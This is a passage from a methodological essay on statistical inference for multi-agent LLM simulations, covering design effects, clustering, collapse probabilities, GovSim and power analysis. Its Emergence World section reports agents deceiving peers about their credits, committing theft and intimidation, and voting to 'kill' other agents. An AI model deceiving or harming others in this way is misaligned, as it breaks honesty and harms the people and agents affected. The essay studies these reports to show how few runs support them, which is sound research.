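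Their own estimates of this resemblance are low, from −0.08 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that agents within a run are identical. The highest value comes from a condition without conversation, and with five runs of eight agents it could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The calculation also pools two groups that had different briefs and never talked to each other, which could hide resemblance within each group. The agents' statements about the budget show some sign of such resemblance. Over the 30 rounds, their wording became more alike within groups than between them, which did not happen when agents reasoned alone.

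Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a much larger effect of interaction. Thirty copies of a small Qwen model solved arithmetic word problems and then revised their answers twice. When the agents saw one another's answers, the final answers were about as varied as a set of 1.8 equally common answers. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, the figure was about 6. This difference did not appear in a second measure based only on whether answers were right or wrong.

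The dependence between agents in a run therefore varies in strength with the task and the measure. A researcher who wants to count agents as separate observations would need evidence that this dependence is negligible, and a handful of runs is too few to provide it.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

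ρ = variance between runs / (variance between runs + variance within runs)

For yes-or-no behaviour, formulas in *PACE* (2026) also lead to ρ by comparing pairs of agents. Suppose half of all agents cooperate. Two agents from different runs then both cooperate 25% of the time. If two agents from the same run both cooperate 37.5% of the time, ρ is (0.375 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With *m* agents in each run, it is

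design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For runs of 12 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. Five such runs contain 60 agents but provide only as much information as 60 / 6.5, or about 9, independent agents. Treating all 60 as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of √6.5, or about 2.5.

The table shows the equivalent number of independent agents for other cases.

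| Correlation ρ | 5 runs of 12 agents | 5 runs of 120 agents | 10 runs of 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 600 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 47 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When the correlation ρ is 0.5, doubling the number of runs doubles the information, but using ten times as many agents in each run adds almost none. This assumes that ρ stays the same as the society grows, which depends on how much agents copy one another.

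### How false replication shrinks error bars

Even a small correlation between donations in the same run matters when each run supplies many of them. Over the five Claude runs, the average first-generation donation was 49.6%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Each run's first generation made 144 donations, for a total of 720. If single donations have a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher who treated all 720 as independent would report a standard error of 15 / √720, or 0.56 points. The researcher would then reject a true average of 45%, which would be eight standard errors away, even though the test over runs did not reject it. A correlation of just 0.07 is enough to explain the difference between the two standard errors, because with 144 donations per run it produces a design effect of about 11.

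In one of their supplementary tests, Zheng and colleagues switched off part of the agents' memory software and compared three runs with conversation to three without. For the grant scenario, they report a p-value of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ with the 48 agents as units and 0.10 with the six runs as units.

Some of this difference comes from the choice of test. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the exact test that Zheng and colleagues used can never give a p-value below 0.10 here. A t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.04, but it assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three runs per group. Even 0.04 is weaker evidence than the agent-level figure appears to provide.

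### Agents that never meet

If agents have no contact, the second premise fails and individual agents may count as separate observations. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, prove a version of this for experiments on people. When the experimenter forms groups at random and members do not affect one another, the individual is the correct unit. When members do affect one another, the calculation must allow for correlation within groups, even though each person was individually assigned at random. Random assignment removes any resemblance that existed beforehand, but interaction then makes members of the same group alike.

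By this rule, the 1,440 agents in the independent world of the music experiment were separate observations, while those in a world with visible counts were not. Agents can also be dependent without interacting, for example if one random draw gives every agent in a run the same scenario.

### Many short games from one prompt

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play 10,000 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for 200,000 decisions. Each game is a complete run, and the main confidence intervals treat it as one unit because the players react to each other and their successive choices are strongly correlated. The conclusions did not change when Han and colleagues repeated their main analyses with larger units, each consisting of ten games that shared a language, a pair of personas and the requested seeds.

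Thousands of games from one prompt are thousands of observations if the claim is about how the model behaves with that exact prompt. But if the claim is about the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, each prompt counts as one observation, and the researcher needs several prompts. This is because all the games from one prompt share the peculiarities of its wording, and running more of them cannot average those out.

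Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, faced this problem with agents that did not interact. Four models filled in mental-health questionnaires as members of 120 demographic groups, with 30 repetitions of each prompt, for 28,800 responses. Keough analysed the average for each combination of model and group, and estimated that treating the responses as interchangeable would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

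Items with a common origin can be very highly correlated. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark with about 45 questions for each industrial maintenance rule, the correlation averages 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points rather than the 1.2 obtained by treating the questions as independent.

### Runs branched from one saved state

Suppose a researcher saves a society after its first generation and continues it ten times with fresh randomness. The ten branches are independent given the saved state, so they are ten observations of what can follow from it. But they all inherit the same twelve strategies, so they form one cluster for a claim about how societies of this model usually end. Ten branches from each of five saved states would give five independent starting points, though the branches would make the estimate for each start more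 precise.

Measuring the same state again adds even less. Zheng and colleagues repeated their questionnaire at temperature 0 on the agents' saved states from existing runs and did not count the results as new runs.

### Runs that are themselves related

Whole runs can also form clusters. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) analysed 3,500 simulated markets, each with three trading agents, but the traders came from only twelve different teams of models. One analysis estimated that a harder distribution of private information increased pricing error by 2.77 units. The standard error was 0.44 when each market counted as an independent observation, which made the effect highly significant. Clustering the errors by team raised it to 3.00, so the effect could easily have been due to chance.

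The team is the appropriate unit for a claim about how model teams behave in general, because running more markets with the same twelve teams does not increase the number of teams observed. Individual markets carry more information if the claim is only about these twelve teams.

Galanis used cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any form of correlation within a cluster, and added a correction for the small number of teams. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) warns that such methods can be inaccurate with few independent groups. A cluster-robust analysis of 60 agents in five runs can therefore still be inaccurate, because it has only five independent groups.

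### Models that use every agent's data

A mixed-effects model can use data from every agent without treating agents in the same run as independent. It includes a random term for each run, which represents whatever raises or lowers cooperation across that run's whole society. If a treatment applies to entire runs, the model compares its effect with the variation between runs, so the number of runs still limits the precision of the estimate.

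The random terms in a statistical model have to match the question being studied. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* analyses 108 game sessions with 972 model-driven agents and gives each session a random intercept, which lets the overall level of cooperation differ between sessions. Its main results, however, are about trends over ten rounds. If chance makes cooperation decline faster in some sessions than in others, the statistical model also needs a random slope for each session. Without one, the standard errors for the trends may be too small.

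A separate test in the same paper compares how much the agents' reasoning changed across three conditions. It has no session term, so it counts all 972 agents as independent. It found no significant difference (p = 0.24), so false replication did not create a spurious effect. But this result is weaker evidence against a difference than a sample of 972 suggests, and the test could have missed a real one.

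### What data from inside a run can show

More data from within a run make the summary of that run more accurate. An average over 144 donations describes a generation better than an average over ten, but it doesn't reduce the differences between societies.

They are also needed to study change over time. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* analyses the course of each 200-round conversation separately, then averages the results over three runs. It also compares the runs in pairs to assess whether the pattern repeats.

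Comparisons within a run can be especially precise because luck that affects the whole society cancels out. In the Donor Game, a researcher could calculate for each run how much more donors gave to recipients with a generous record than to those with a stingy one. A society that was generous overall would give more to both kinds of recipient, so the difference would be largely unaffected. The test would use the five differences, one from each run, as its data.

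The record of a single run can show how cooperation collapsed, including which strategy first led an agent to refuse a gift and which agents responded by giving less. Only further runs can show whether other collapses follow the same path.

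## Average cooperation or probability of collapse: what to compare

After reducing each run to one number, researchers still have to choose the quantity they want to estimate from those numbers (the estimand). "Which model cooperates more?" can mean which has better average results or which has a lower risk of collapse, and the model that does better on one may do worse on the other.

Suppose two models play a game with scores from 0 to 100. Model A's societies always reach 60. Model B's societies reach 100 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four. Both models average 60, but A's societies never collapse, while B's collapse in 40% of runs.

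| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Useful for someone who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 | runs many societies and adds up the results |
| Median | 60 | 100 | wants to know how a typical run ends |
| Probability of collapse | 0% | 40% | runs one society and can't afford to lose it |
| Worst of five runs, on average | 60 | 8 | has to prepare for bad luck |
| Probability that all five runs cooperate | 100% | 8% | runs five societies that must all work |

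The mean suits an operator who can offset one society's losses with another's gains. Over 1,000 societies, B's average would almost certainly fall between 55 and 65, so B would carry little more risk than A. An operator with only one society can't offset a collapse this way, so B's 40% chance of collapse matters most.

The median is the middle value when the runs are sorted. It works well if most runs end near it, but it can be very misleading for a model like B, whose median would still be 100 if 49% of its societies collapsed and would be 0 if 51% did.

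A model's worst result tends to fall as the number of runs increases. For model B, it averages 60 with one run, 8 with five and less than 1 with ten. Comparing worst results is therefore fair only if both models had the same number of runs.

If a model cooperates in each run independently with probability *q*, it cooperates in all *k* runs with probability *q*ᵏ. Even at *q* = 90%, all ten of ten runs cooperate only 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues applied this standard to coding agents by counting the tasks solved in all five attempts. When *q* is itself estimated from a few runs, raising it to a power gives too high an answer on average. If six of ten runs cooperate, 0.6³ is 22%, but only 20 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so 17% is the better estimate for *k* = 3.

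Some of these quantities also need a threshold for cooperation. If a society must score at least 50, A always succeeds, but if it must score at least 70, A always fails and B becomes the safer choice. Researchers should set the threshold before they see any results.

### Recognising two-peaked outcomes

B's runs end near one of two values and rarely in between, so the mean doesn't describe any actual run. The same is true of the averaged Claude curve in the Donor Game.

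A plot of every run shows this best. When a paper reports only a mean and a standard deviation, readers can still check how close the standard deviation is to its largest possible value. For scores between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *H*, with mean *m*, that maximum is

√((*H* − *m*)(*m* − *L*))

if the calculation divides by the number of runs. For B it is √(40 × 60), or 49, and B's standard deviation is exactly 49. A value close to the maximum means that most runs ended near one extreme or the other.

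### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports both averages and survival rates for GovSim, a game about a shared resource. In its fishery scenario, five agents live by a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock.

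Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners on a polluted river. A run lasts at most 12 months. Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. The probability of collapse within a year is one minus the survival rate, so a run counts as surviving even if its stock would have collapsed in month 13.

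Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario at temperature 0, and acknowledged that some randomness remained. The table shows how many runs survived for the five models that had at least one surviving run. Every run of the other models collapsed.

| Model (2023 and 2024) | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 47% |
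| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7% |

The overall survival rate mixes differences between scenarios with differences between runs. GPT-4 Turbo survived every fishery run, while all five of its pasture runs collapsed after exactly two months. Scenarios account for nearly four fifths of the variance in its survival, so its overall rate of 40% doesn't mean that each society had a 40% chance of surviving. The ranking of models also depends on the scenario, since GPT-4o leads overall but Claude 3 Opus did better in the pasture.

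Even there, one of the five Claude 3 Opus runs ended after three months. The other four lasted the full 12, so the average was 10.2 months.

### Equal survival times, unequal risks

Piatti and colleagues then gave the agents a hint based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a specific amount. The hint lengthened survival by an average of four months across models and scenarios. With it, two of the weaker models had the same mean survival time in the fishery, just as A and B had the same mean score.

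| Fishery with the hint | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean survival time | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
| Runs that survived | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average life of the collapsed runs | 2 months | 7 months |
| Average catch per agent | 42 tons | 62 tons |

The fourth row follows from the others. GPT-3.5's three surviving runs account for 36 of its 40 months, leaving four for the two that collapsed. GPT-3.5's standard deviation is close to 5.3, the maximum possible for this mean, as expected when runs either fail early or last to the end.

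GPT-3.5 therefore did better on survival rate and Llama 3 8B on the size of the catch, while the two tied on mean survival time. With five runs each, any of these differences could be due to chance. But the metrics could rank the models differently even if each were estimated perfectly, and more runs wouldn't settle which model is preferable.

A society can also survive every run while using its resource poorly. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both survived all five fishery runs without the hint, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each and GPT-4 Turbo's caught 109, out of a possible 120. GPT-4o's agents preserved the fish stock partly by taking much less than they safely could.

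The risk of collapse also depends on disturbances during a run. In another test with GPT-4o, four agents had three months to establish a norm before a selfish newcomer joined them. Five of the 15 runs survived, compared with eight of 15 in the ordinary game. Someone who expects newcomers would want to estimate the probability of collapse after one joins, which the ordinary survival rate doesn't measure.

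### What the reproductions found

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on GovSim, and two groups tried to reproduce the original GovSim results in 2025. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishery simulation three times with each of eight of the original models. Without the hint, each model survived or collapsed as it had in the original study. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely replicated the original findings, and found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

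The spread between runs was harder to reproduce than the average, and it can change even when the average stays the same. GPT-4o's average catch was 71.4 tons per agent in the original and 71.3 in the repeat by Curvo and colleagues, but the standard deviation fell from 7.7 to 0.6. GPT-4 Turbo went from an average of 109 tons, with a standard deviation of 8, to exactly 120 tons in every run. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, and OpenAI may have changed its servers or models between the two studies.

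The results with the hint differed more. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B now survived all three runs, whereas Llama 3 8B had previously survived one run in five. If its true survival rate were 20%, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.8%. The original runs may have been unlucky, or a difference between the set-ups may have affected the results, since Curvo and colleagues had to update the simulation's software. GPT-3.5 also now caught more than Llama 3 8B, at 89 tons per agent compared with 66, reversing the earlier order.

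Curvo and colleagues considered three runs enough to check whether their results fell within the original margin of error, though they acknowledged that readers might see this as a limitation. Three runs may well be enough for a model that always survives or always fails, but their experiment with mixed groups includes a case where three are too few. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent survived every time, and groups of two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o mini agents collapsed after one month every time. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o mini agents, the runs lasted 3, 4 and 12 months.

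The first month's catch may explain this. In single-model groups, DeepSeek-V3 agents took about 10 tons each and GPT-4o mini agents took 20. At those rates, three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o mini agents would take 70 tons in the first month. Curvo and colleagues found that single-model groups typically collapsed when the first catch exceeded 70% of the stock and survived when it was below half. A group that took 70 tons would be close to the collapse threshold, so its survival could depend on the later discussion, and small samples are least reliable for such groups.

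### What runs without a collapse can rule out

GPT-4o's five surviving fishery runs don't show that its lake never dies. If each run collapses with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* runs all survive with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. At *p* = 20%, five runs would all survive 33% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean series has a probability of only 5%:

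upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, 0.05^(1/5) is 0.55, so the bound is 45%.

| Runs, all without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With about 30 or more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean series of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. Like a p-value, the 95% is not the probability that a claim about the true rate is correct.

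The calculation applies only to the conditions of the runs. Adding the three clean runs of Curvo and colleagues to GPT-4o's original five would reduce the bound for the fishery to 31%, provided that both groups used the same model under the same conditions. That bound wouldn't apply to the pasture, where four of GPT-4o's five runs collapsed even though the arithmetic of the resource was identical.

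Even a model with a true collapse rate of 2% has a 70% chance of at least one collapse in 59 runs, so it would usually fail a test that allows none. A test that allows one collapse needs 93 runs to establish the same 5% bound. Researchers have to choose the test in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they add runs after seeing a collapse.

Piatti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a full run cost $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4. At those prices, 59 runs would have cost $295 with GPT-4o and $1,770 with GPT-4. They spent about $1,500 on hosted models for their whole project.

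Exact bounds can also be calculated when some runs fail. Two of Claude's five runs in the Donor Game failed, which is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 5% to 85% (two-sided 95% interval).

### A behavioural type seen in two runs

Researchers often run expensive models the fewest times. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option.

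Seven of the nine model set-ups had five runs each. The other two, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, had one run each, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute to their budget. A run cost $55.49 with o1-preview and $8.39 with o3-mini at high effort. GPT-4o had five runs at $7.16 each, only slightly less than the high-effort o3-mini run.

The study sorts models into four types. Some become more cooperative over time, some increasingly defect, some never change, and some are "unstable", swinging between cooperation and defection. The unstable type consists only of the two models that were run once. Both did swing during their run, but one run isn't enough to establish that this is typical of the model. As with collapses, a pattern that appears in one run out of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a frequency as low as 5%.

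For some results, the study calculates confidence intervals by resampling models and then runs within each model. This sensibly treats the run as the unit of analysis. But o1-preview has only one run, so resampling always returns that same run and can't show how much other runs would have differed.

The study's main conclusion, that reasoning models cooperated less than the others, has better support. Over five runs with o1-mini, 69% of contributions were 5 tokens or less. The four models without reasoning, also run five times each, never contributed so little. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The result doesn't extend to every game, since van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning training helped in GovSim.

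The problem with models A and B also appears in this study, but for single decisions. Agents using o3-mini at low effort contributed 9.28 tokens on average, and o1-preview agents contributed 9.24. But o3-mini agents never gave 15 tokens or more, while o1-preview agents did so 44% of the time and gave 5 or fewer 51% of the time. Judged only by average contributions, the two models would have seemed equally cooperative.

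### Emergence World

The most widely reported comparison of 2026 uses one published run per model. In May, the company Emergence AI released results from five simulated towns, or worlds, each with ten agents over 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools. They died if they ran out of energy, and the rules forbade violence, theft, arson and deception. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the numbers of survivors come from *Emergence World*, a longer paper by the company's researchers, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026).

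| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |

Press coverage soon turned these figures into a ranking of models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported in Fortune that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days. According to Verdict, the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said the agents "behaved very differently based on their underlying model".

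In both reports, the company says that it ran every configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied but each world's overall behaviour stayed the same. It published results from only one "representative" run per world, without saying how many others there were or how far the numbers ranged. If "several" meant five, a different kind of outcome could still occur in up to 45% of runs. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about the ranking of models, and note that they chose cheaper models instead of each company's best.

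The ranking also depends on whether one compares total crimes or crimes per day. Gemini's world had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted almost four times as long, so both had about 46 crimes a day. A total over the whole run makes a society look more peaceful if its members die early. For the same reason, GPT-5 mini's total of two crimes is weak evidence of how safe its society was.

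Claude's world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious statements, then checked them against the simulation's records. They confirmed 18 deceptions in Claude's world, 12 in the mixed world, 5 in Gemini's and 4 in Grok's. In nearly all of Claude's cases, an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The length of the run matters here too, since Grok's 4 deceptions in about four days are nearly the same rate as Claude's 18 in 15 days.

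The company also reported that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up theft and intimidation in the mixed world. The paper's breakdown by agent provides little evidence for the shift in forbidden acts, since the two Claude agents had only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. With one published run of each world, nobody can tell whether the other models caused this or whether a Claude-only world would sometimes have a thief too. The breakdown adds up to 237 violations for the whole mixed world, compared with 352 crimes in the company's earlier report, so even the count for a single world depends on the source.

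Emergence followed this in September with a second simulation, a 16-day trial of seven identical worlds run by different models (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). The experimenters introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and false information, and some agents voted to "kill" another after accepting false claims without checking them. These events show that such agents can behave this way, but Barkley mentions no repeated runs from which to estimate how often they do.

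### The case for one long run

Akkil and colleagues argue that tests lasting minutes or hours miss slow changes in how agents behave, because small early differences need time to build up. Five three-day runs would fit the same budget as one 15-day run, but in the published worlds they would have missed the extinction of both the Grok and the GPT-5 mini societies.

Long runs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. In the mixed world, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. One such case shows that the behaviour is possible, and researchers can then design a shorter experiment to measure how often it happens.

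A single run is much better evidence that something can happen than that it can't. One extinct society is enough to show that Grok agents can die out under these rules, but one society without crime is compatible with crime in up to 95% of runs. Repeated runs are therefore much more necessary for the claim that Claude's societies are safe than for the claim that Grok's can fail.

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and that the Grok and GPT-5 mini societies had died by then. A study could therefore use many seven-day runs to estimate the probability of early collapse, and continue a few of them to day 15 to look for behaviour that takes longer to develop.

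## How many seeds are needed to compare two models

The number of seeds needed to compare two models depends on the size of the gap between them, the spread between runs and what is being measured. About 16 independent runs per model are enough to detect a difference as large as the typical spread between runs, and about 63 are enough to detect a difference half that size. If the models are compared on how often their societies cooperate, 20 to 30 runs per model can usually separate a rate of 60% from one of 20%, but separating 95% from 90% takes more than 400.

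An experiment in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the spread matters. Five agents, each using a different small model, use energy for every token they generate and gain energy by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out stays inactive until another agent donates some. The researchers ran two versions with five seeds each, telling agents to maximise their own energy in one and the group's energy in the other. The group objective kept each of the two largest models active for 5.2 more of the 30 rounds.

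| Model | Active rounds, own energy | Active rounds, group's energy | Seeds needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 (standard deviation 9.5) | 19.2 (2.6) | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 (1.6) | 10.4 (1.7) | 2 |

The last column comes from the first formula below. Although the gap was the same, five seeds were plenty for Qwen3.5-9B but far too few for Qwen3-8B.

### Power and the two formulas

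Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and reject the hypothesis of no difference when the p-value is below 0.05. At 80% power, one in five experiments will miss a real difference of the planned size.

Suppose each model has *n* runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the true averages differ by Δ. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is σ√(2/*n*). The test rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around Δ, and 80% of them will pass that line if Δ lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Δ must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors, which gives

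*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of runs needed to compare them. Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula for coding agents, where it gives 9 runs for a gap of two percentage points and 36 for a gap of one.

For proportions, such as the share of runs that end in cooperation, nobody has to estimate the spread separately. A run that counts as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so

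*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 60% and 20%, the variances are 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 0.40. The squared gap between the rates is 0.16, so each model needs 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.16 = 19.6 runs, which rounds up to 20.

The table also shows what these runs would cost at $10.21 each, the 2024 price that Vallinder and Hughes give for a Donor Game run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

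| Difference to detect | Seeds per model | Cost per model (2024 price) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages one standard deviation apart | 16 | $163 |
| Averages half a standard deviation apart | 63 | $643 |
| Cooperation in 60% or 20% of runs | 20 | $204 |
| Cooperation in 60% or 40% of runs | 95 | $970 |
| Cooperation in 95% or 90% of runs | about 430 | about $4,400 |

Comparing two equally expensive models costs twice as much as running one. Vallinder and Hughes hoped that their set-up would inspire inexpensive benchmarks, and five Claude runs cost only $51. At that price per run, however, the comparison of two fairly reliable models in the last row would have cost almost $9,000. It may still be worth making, because a model that cooperates in 95% of runs fails to cooperate half as often as one that cooperates in 90%. The 430 runs for one model would have cost $39 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, at nine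 cents a run.

The choice of which quantity to compare can matter more than the number of runs. Models A and B from the earlier example both average 60, so no number of runs will reveal a difference between their averages. But their collapse rates are 0% and 40%, and 16 runs per model are enough to detect that difference with 80% power, even with the stricter test described below.

### The smallest difference a study can detect

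A researcher who can't choose the number of runs can turn the first formula around. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a study would find with 80% power:

Δ = 2.80 × σ × √(2/*n*)

| Runs per model | Minimum detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.2 |

First-generation giving in the five Claude runs had a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. If another model's runs varied as much, five runs of each model would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take 70 runs of each.

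A study that finds no significant difference should report this number, because the study could have missed smaller gaps. Tomašević and colleagues compared 30 runs of their simulated technology forum with 30 real periods of 30 days and found overlapping 99% confidence intervals for the number of users and of new threads. They also report a power analysis showing that smaller differences would be hard to detect at a threshold of 0.01, so they treat the overlap as rough agreement and not as equivalence. With 2.58 in place of 1.96 for the stricter threshold, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gap of about 0.9 standard deviations for 30 runs against 30 periods.

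### What three or five runs can show

Small experiments also face a limit that doesn't depend on σ. A rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, sorts all the runs by outcome and checks whether one model's runs tend to rank higher, without assuming a particular distribution of outcomes. If the two models don't differ, every way of dividing the ranks between them is equally likely.

With three runs per model, the six results can be divided between the models in 20 ways, and in two of these one model has the three highest results. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10, the limit that Zheng and colleagues met in their six-run test. More runs lower this limit quickly.

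| Runs per model | Ways to divide the ranks | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

Fisher's exact test applies the same reasoning to yes-or-no outcomes. Three of the five Claude societies in the Donor Game built up cooperation, and none of the five GPT-4o societies did. There are 120 ways to place three successes among ten runs. All three are Claude societies in ten of these and GPT-4o societies in another ten, so the p-value is 20/120, or 0.17. Counted this way, the results don't establish that Claude societies succeed more often.

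The same ten runs may still show that Claude societies end up richer. If all five Claude societies finished with more than every GPT-4o society, the rank test gives a p-value of 0.0079. A success count discards how far apart the runs were, and that information matters when there are so few runs.

With five runs per model, the weakest results that reach significance in Fisher's test are four successes against none and five against one (p = 0.048 for both). If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, only about 14% of experiments would reach significance, and those would all show a gap of at least 80 points when the true gap is 40. If researchers publish only the significant differences from small studies, the published gaps are likely to be too large.

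### Why the formulas fail for two-peaked outcomes

Both formulas assume that a model's average over *n* runs follows a bell curve, and the first also assumes that σ is known. These assumptions suit the coding benchmark fairly well, because each score is an average over 500 tasks. There, 11 of 12 sets of scores passed a test for normality, although Bjarnason and colleagues point out that the test is weak with only ten scores per set. But if each run of a simulated society ends in either lasting cooperation or collapse, five runs can produce only six different success rates, so a bell curve is a rougher approximation.

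The choice of test changes the result. With each Donor Game success counted as 1 and each failure as 0, an ordinary t-test comparing Claude and GPT-4o gives p = 0.04, while Fisher's test gives p = 0.17. If both models had the same success rate, the t-test would report a difference significant at the 5% level in up to about 6% of such experiments, and Fisher's test in no more than about 2%. The t-test is slightly too lenient here and Fisher's test is too strict, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than 0.04 suggests but stronger than 0.17 does.

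A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of the spread when one outcome is rare. A model that cooperates in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of cooperating in all of the first five, and the estimated standard deviation of its success rate is then zero. If the other model also cooperated in all five of its runs, the first formula would imply that no more runs were needed.

The formulas also underestimate how many runs Fisher's test needs. With 20 runs per model, the test detects the difference between 60% and 20% only about 65% of the time. A standard correction raises the requirement for 80% power to about 28 runs per model. It raises the other two figures for proportions from 95 to about 107 and from 430 to about 474.

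For bell-shaped outcomes, the correction is small unless the number of runs is tiny. A t-test needs 64 runs instead of 63 to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, and 17 instead of 16 to detect a gap of one standard deviation. For a gap of two standard deviations, it needs 6 instead of 4.

### Many comparisons from the same runs

Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. With 15 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. To limit this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 tests a p-value must be below 0.0033 to be significant.

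This correction can be impossible to pass with five runs, as it was in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026). A language model wrote messages meant to make a population of 80 agents cooperate, and the study compared three ways of choosing among them. The first maximised cooperation without restriction, the second screened out manipulative messages by fixed rules, and the third, full governance, applied those rules and also favoured gentler messages. An equation, not a language model, set each agent's probability of cooperating, based on its disposition and its exposure to the messages.

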